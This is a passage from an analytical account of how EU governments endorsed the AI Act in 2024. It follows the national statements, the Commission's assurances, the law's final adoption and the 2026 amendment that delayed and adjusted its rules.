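COREPER I met on Friday 2 February at 9:30. The Council of the EU's provisional agenda, *Vorläufige Tagesordnung* (2024), lists the AI Act as item 17, the tenth of eleven items planned for discussion that day, after laws on urban waste water and rest periods for coach drivers. The presidency could have listed it for approval without discussion only if it had expected no delegation to speak.

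According to the Council of the EU's summary record, the committee "analysed and confirmed agreement on the final compromise text" and authorised its chair to write to Parliament with a view to an agreement at first reading. Austria, Slovakia and the Commission added statements. The three-sentence entry on the outcome contains no vote count or account of what the deputies said.

The Council used the same standard sentences that week for a law on donated blood, tissues and cells and for another on construction products, so "confirmed agreement" is poor evidence of how many governments supported the AI Act. The claim of unanimity comes from other sources. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, spoke of a "unanimous endorsement by all Member States". Journalists also reported a unanimous decision, as did the German economy ministry in a press release (BMWK 2024).

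Accounts that call the endorsement unanimous are probably right, because Germany, France and Italy had dropped their opposition and neither Austria nor Slovakia announced a vote against. But COREPER has no legislative vote, so "unanimous" can only mean that every government, including several with reservations, was willing to let the text go forward.

### The Austrian and Slovak statements

Austria set out its concerns at length in its *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024). It questioned whether a law regulating a market should deal with police practices at all, an objection some governments had raised in 2022 when they asked for a separate police law. It considered the exceptions for live facial recognition in public places too broad, though it acknowledged the safeguards negotiators had added. It also wanted to ban police from using biometric data to identify people in recorded material. The Act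 only classes this use as high-risk and requires authorisation for it. Austria also wanted to ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which the Act bans only in part.

Austria also objected to the rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Participants could avoid fines, which Austria considered incompatible with EU data protection law and with the independence of data protection authorities. It also argued that Article 54 authorised the reuse of any personal data in a sandbox, including sensitive data, for purposes people could not foresee. This was somewhat overstated, since the article applied only to systems serving a substantial public interest and only where anonymous data would not be enough. The German government, by contrast, counted the sandbox rules among its successes in the negotiations.

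Austria's last point concerned consumers. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list only within the eight areas the law already named, so it could not add virtual assistants or connected products even if it later concluded they were dangerous enough to belong there.

The Slovak Republic (2024) encouraged the Commission to clarify the definition of an AI system in line with the OECD's work. This added little, because the agreed text already required the Commission to write guidelines on the definition. Slovakia also declared that the Act did not prevent governments from regulating people's private, non-professional use of AI, as long as no other EU law did so.

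The second point was not obvious. According to the first recital of the January draft, the Act prevents governments from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to do so. Read broadly, this could also stop governments from restricting private use, although the Act places no duties on people who use AI privately. Slovakia put the narrower reading on record, but its statement cannot bind a court.

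### The Commission's statement and what France gained

The Commission's statement was more important politically, because the Commission would apply much of the law. A source in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* described the outcome as a unanimous agreement with a declaration that met the wishes of "some of us". The agreed text already dealt with most of the four subjects in the European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work*.

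| Subject | Already in the agreed text | Added by the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery and other regulated products | Guidance on how the Act fits with product law | An expert group of national authorities to help with the guidance |
| Summary of a model's training data | A template from the AI Office, and protection of trade secrets | Detailed guidance on the duty to publish the summary |
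| Threshold for systemic risk | A duty to adapt it to technical progress | A general assurance of flexibility |
| Biometric systems and emotion recognition | The right of member states to adopt stricter rules | Nothing new |

The expert group was the clearest addition. It would advise on how to avoid duplicate procedures and on terms such as "safety component", which help determine whether a product counts as high-risk. This partly answered Wissing's concern about double regulation, but it fell well short of what his spokesman had described, because the Act would still apply to medical devices and the group would only advise on how. The statement also contains nothing specific to small companies. The assurance on biometrics was closer to the concerns of Austria, and of Germany, which had wanted a complete ban on live identification in public places.

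Agence Europe reported that France had won two concessions on the text itself, regular updates of the threshold and a recital on trade secrets that future delegated acts would have to take into account. The presidency's note of 26 January already required the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved. It also already included a recital on trade secrets, recital 60k, under which the summary of training data should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, taking due account of trade secrets.

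France is very unlikely to have won the threshold rule in the last week, because the rule was in the articles, which negotiators had closed in December, and governments had been discussing how to update the threshold in November. It is more plausible that France influenced the trade secrets recital, because negotiators were still working on the recitals in January. Brantner had also told the Bundestag committee in December that France interpreted the copyright rules differently from Germany. If France secured the recital's wording, it must have done so before 26 January, while Germany was still undecided and a blocking minority was still possible.

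France's later account puts more weight on the Commission's promises. In a May 2024 statement, France restated its support for the Commission's declaration and listed the expert groups, the template for training data and the flexible updating of the rules for models (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). These closely match the conditions France had set in February.

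The French economy ministry told Agence Europe after the meeting that the "French position has become favourable because we have been heard". But another source told the agency that the definition of models with systemic risk had not changed, and that France would have to pay "close attention" when the Commission drafted the delegated acts.

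## From endorsement to law, and what became of the assurances

After COREPER I endorsed the AI Act on 2 February 2024, Parliament had to adopt the text unchanged before the June elections, and ministers then had to vote on it.

### From Parliament to the Official Journal

Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties voted jointly on 13 February and approved the deal by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. A rejection would have sent the negotiators back to work with little more than two months of sittings left. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024), the committee chairs presented the whole negotiated text as a single amendment to the Commission's proposal, number 808. No one tabled another, although members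 could still do so before the full Parliament voted. Parliament adopted the text on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release.

Parliament voted on the text before the lawyer-linguists had finished checking it, so it issued a corrected version in April through its corrigendum procedure. Under that procedure, a correction counts as approved unless a political group or enough members quickly ask for a vote. The lawyer-linguists could not change the substance of the rules, but they renumbered much of the law. For example, the exemption from fines for companies in regulatory sandboxes moved from Article 53(4) to Article 57(12), and the Council had to reissue Austria's objections with the new numbers (Council of the EU, *Adoção do ato legislativo*, 2024).

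The file then returned to COREPER I. In the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2024), dated 14 May, the Council's secretariat asked the deputies to confirm their agreement and send the law to ministers as an "A" item. They did so the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024). At this point a government could no longer change the text, but it could announce a vote against the law or attach a statement to the minutes. If enough governments had refused to approve the law, it would have gone to a second reading with the newly elected Parliament.

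Ministers adopted the law on 21 May, unanimously, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024). The Official Journal published it on 12 July and it entered into force on 1 August. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most other rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later.

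### The statements of May 2024

Austria's statement seems to have been the only one when the secretariat first circulated the papers on 14 May. France had added its own by the next day.

In a statement, France welcomed the law, asked for an implementation that would help European innovation and recalled the Commission's February promises. It wanted updates to the model rules, "in particular for the classification parameters", which include the computation threshold for systemic risk. The statement did not bind the Commission, but it gave France a published list to refer to later.

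Austria largely repeated its February objections on police use of biometrics, data protection in sandboxes and the limits of the high-risk list, but it did not vote against the law. It has gained little since. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it kept the exceptions for live facial recognition, sandbox participants' protection from fines and the limits on the Commission's power to extend the high-risk list. It also allowed more companies to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems, under strict conditions.

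### The expert group and the guidance on medical devices

A few days after the February meeting, Kroet's *Commission sets up expert group for AI trade secrets, copyright questions* used meeting documents to report national positions that do not appear in the Council's published record. Germany's representative supported the new group of national officials, asked for clarity on how the Act fitted with other laws, and had questions about police and border systems. France wanted more clarity on trade secrets, and Hungary on law enforcement.

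The Act also created a permanent body of member state representatives, the AI Board, which first met on 10 September 2024. By October, it was setting up six sub-groups, including one on general-purpose AI and one on the overlap with the medical device rules, according to the European AI Office's *AI Office, AI Act and AI Board* (2024). None of the six dealt specifically with machinery. A further group, for the authorities that enforce the Act, was to follow in late 2025. This gave governments a forum for their questions, but the Act would have provided most of it without the February promise.

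In June 2025, the AI Board and its counterpart for medical devices, the Medical Device Coordination Group, jointly published answers to common questions about complying with both the AI Act and medical device law. Manufacturers could combine the two sets of technical documentation and add the AI requirements to their existing quality management systems. This partly addressed the concern about double regulation that Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, had raised. But the guidance was not binding, and manufacturers still had to comply with both laws.

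### The training-data template and the threshold

In spring 2024, the European Audiovisual Observatory's *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* expected the template for summarising training data "in the near future". The Commission published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before model providers had to start using it. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the 10% of web domains from which they collected the most content, though small companies can list fewer. They can describe licensed and other private data in more general terms.

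This met most of France's concern about trade secrets. It was less useful to copyright holders, who often need to know whether a developer used a particular work. Organisations from Europe's creative industries complained within days that the template and the related guidance did not protect their members' rights effectively.

France had less success with the threshold. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on how to count training computation and on when a company that modifies a model takes on the provider's duties, but left the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. The 2026 amendment did not change it either.

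By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. The French developer Mistral had released one of them, Mistral Large 2, in July 2024, and Epoch AI estimated its training computation at about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. If that estimate is right, Mistral passed the threshold less than six months after France asked the Commission to reassess it. A higher threshold would have spared the company the stricter duties for that model, so on this point France had not got what it wanted from the assurance of flexibility.

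### The code of practice

Codes of practice were the part of the law closest to what France, Germany and Italy had proposed in their non-paper. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose AI in consultation with about a thousand participants, including developers, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate on 1 August, the day before the providers' duties began to apply.

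OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Companies from all three countries behind the non-paper also signed, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the Italian firms Almawave and Domyn. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The signatures are some evidence that the three governments were right about the method, since most leading Western developers accepted detailed commitments they had helped to shape. But the developers signed knowing that the duties would apply to them anyway. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026, whereas the non-paper would not have allowed fines at first.

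The 2026 amendment slightly weakened the code. Previously, the Commission could have approved a code by implementing act and given it general validity across the EU. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) states that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies.

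### The 2026 amendment

By late 2025, the technical standards for high-risk systems were behind schedule and many governments had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. On 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of changes that would postpone the high-risk rules due to apply on 2 August 2026. If the institutions did not agree on the changes before then, companies would have to follow rules for which the standards did not yet exist.

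The Council followed much the same procedure as in 2022 and 2023, but faster. On 13 March 2026, the Permanent Representatives Committee agreed on a negotiating mandate for Cyprus, which held the presidency. In 2022, ministers had agreed on the mandate. It is unclear whether COREPER I or COREPER II handled the file in 2026, because the Council's papers name only the "Permanent Representatives Committee", but one reference code points to the Antici group and so to COREPER II.

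In the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note for the committee's meeting on 22 April, the presidency asked for more room to negotiate. As in 2023, it asked delegations where they could be flexible, this time on five open topics. The table below compares the starting positions with the final law, using that note and a comparison by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

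| Topic | Council | Parliament | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products under sectoral safety laws | Against moving all sectors out of the Act's main high-risk rules | Move all sectors | Move machinery only |
| AI systems built on the same company's model | Supervision by the AI Office alone | National authorities may also act | AI Office alone, with exceptions such as police and financial institutions |
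| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | By 2 December 2027 | Earlier | By 2 August 2027 |
| AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | Ban | Ban | Ban from December 2026 |

The dispute over products was the hardest to settle. The Act has two lists of product safety laws. Manufacturers of products covered by the first list must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by the second, most of those requirements apply only once the EU writes them into the relevant product safety law. Parliament wanted to move every law on the first list, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts, to the second.

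The presidency told the committee that there was no support in the Council for "such a radical change". Instead, it offered several ways to reduce duplication and asked which further concessions governments could accept. The last of its four options was to move some laws, such as the one on machinery. Cuatrecasas traces the machinery solution to the Council's March mandate, but the April note presents it as a further step towards Parliament, to be taken only if needed.

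The trilogue in late April failed over this question (Köver 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, and the Permanent Representatives Committee confirmed it six days later. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release. That was 100 fewer votes in favour than the original Act received, and most of the difference came from abstentions. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

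### New dates and product rules

The rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as employment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

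The delay gives companies more time to start selling systems that may never have to meet the new requirements. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model under the old rules as long as the design does not change.

Machinery makers gained the most. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028, so the protection should return through that law. Medical devices, toys and lifts remain under the Act, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the Act's requirements can be limited because sectoral law already offers equal protection. The presidency had proposed implementing acts for this, and the Council's press release on the adoption still mentions them. The published law requires delegated acts, which give Parliament a say.

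The European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the machinery exemption and what it saw as a back door for further deregulation, Köver reported. The final text limits that risk because the Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection, though much depends on how it judges equivalence. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly gained time. That is fair for most high-risk systems, whose requirements are largely unchanged. It is less accurate for machinery, and for products whose AI no longer counts as a "safety component" under the new law's narrower definition.

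The amendment reopened the part of the February 2024 settlement that had worried Wissing. The legislators gave machinery makers something close to what his spokesman had wanted for medical devices, but kept medical devices under the Act.

The 2026 amendments barely changed the compromise on foundation models. Apart from the change to the codes, the articles on model providers' duties and systemic risk are the same as before, and none of the five topics put to the committee in April concerned them. The Council and Parliament also switched positions. In 2023, the Council presidency had pressed Parliament for lighter rules, but in 2026 Parliament wanted to exempt more products and the Council held it back.
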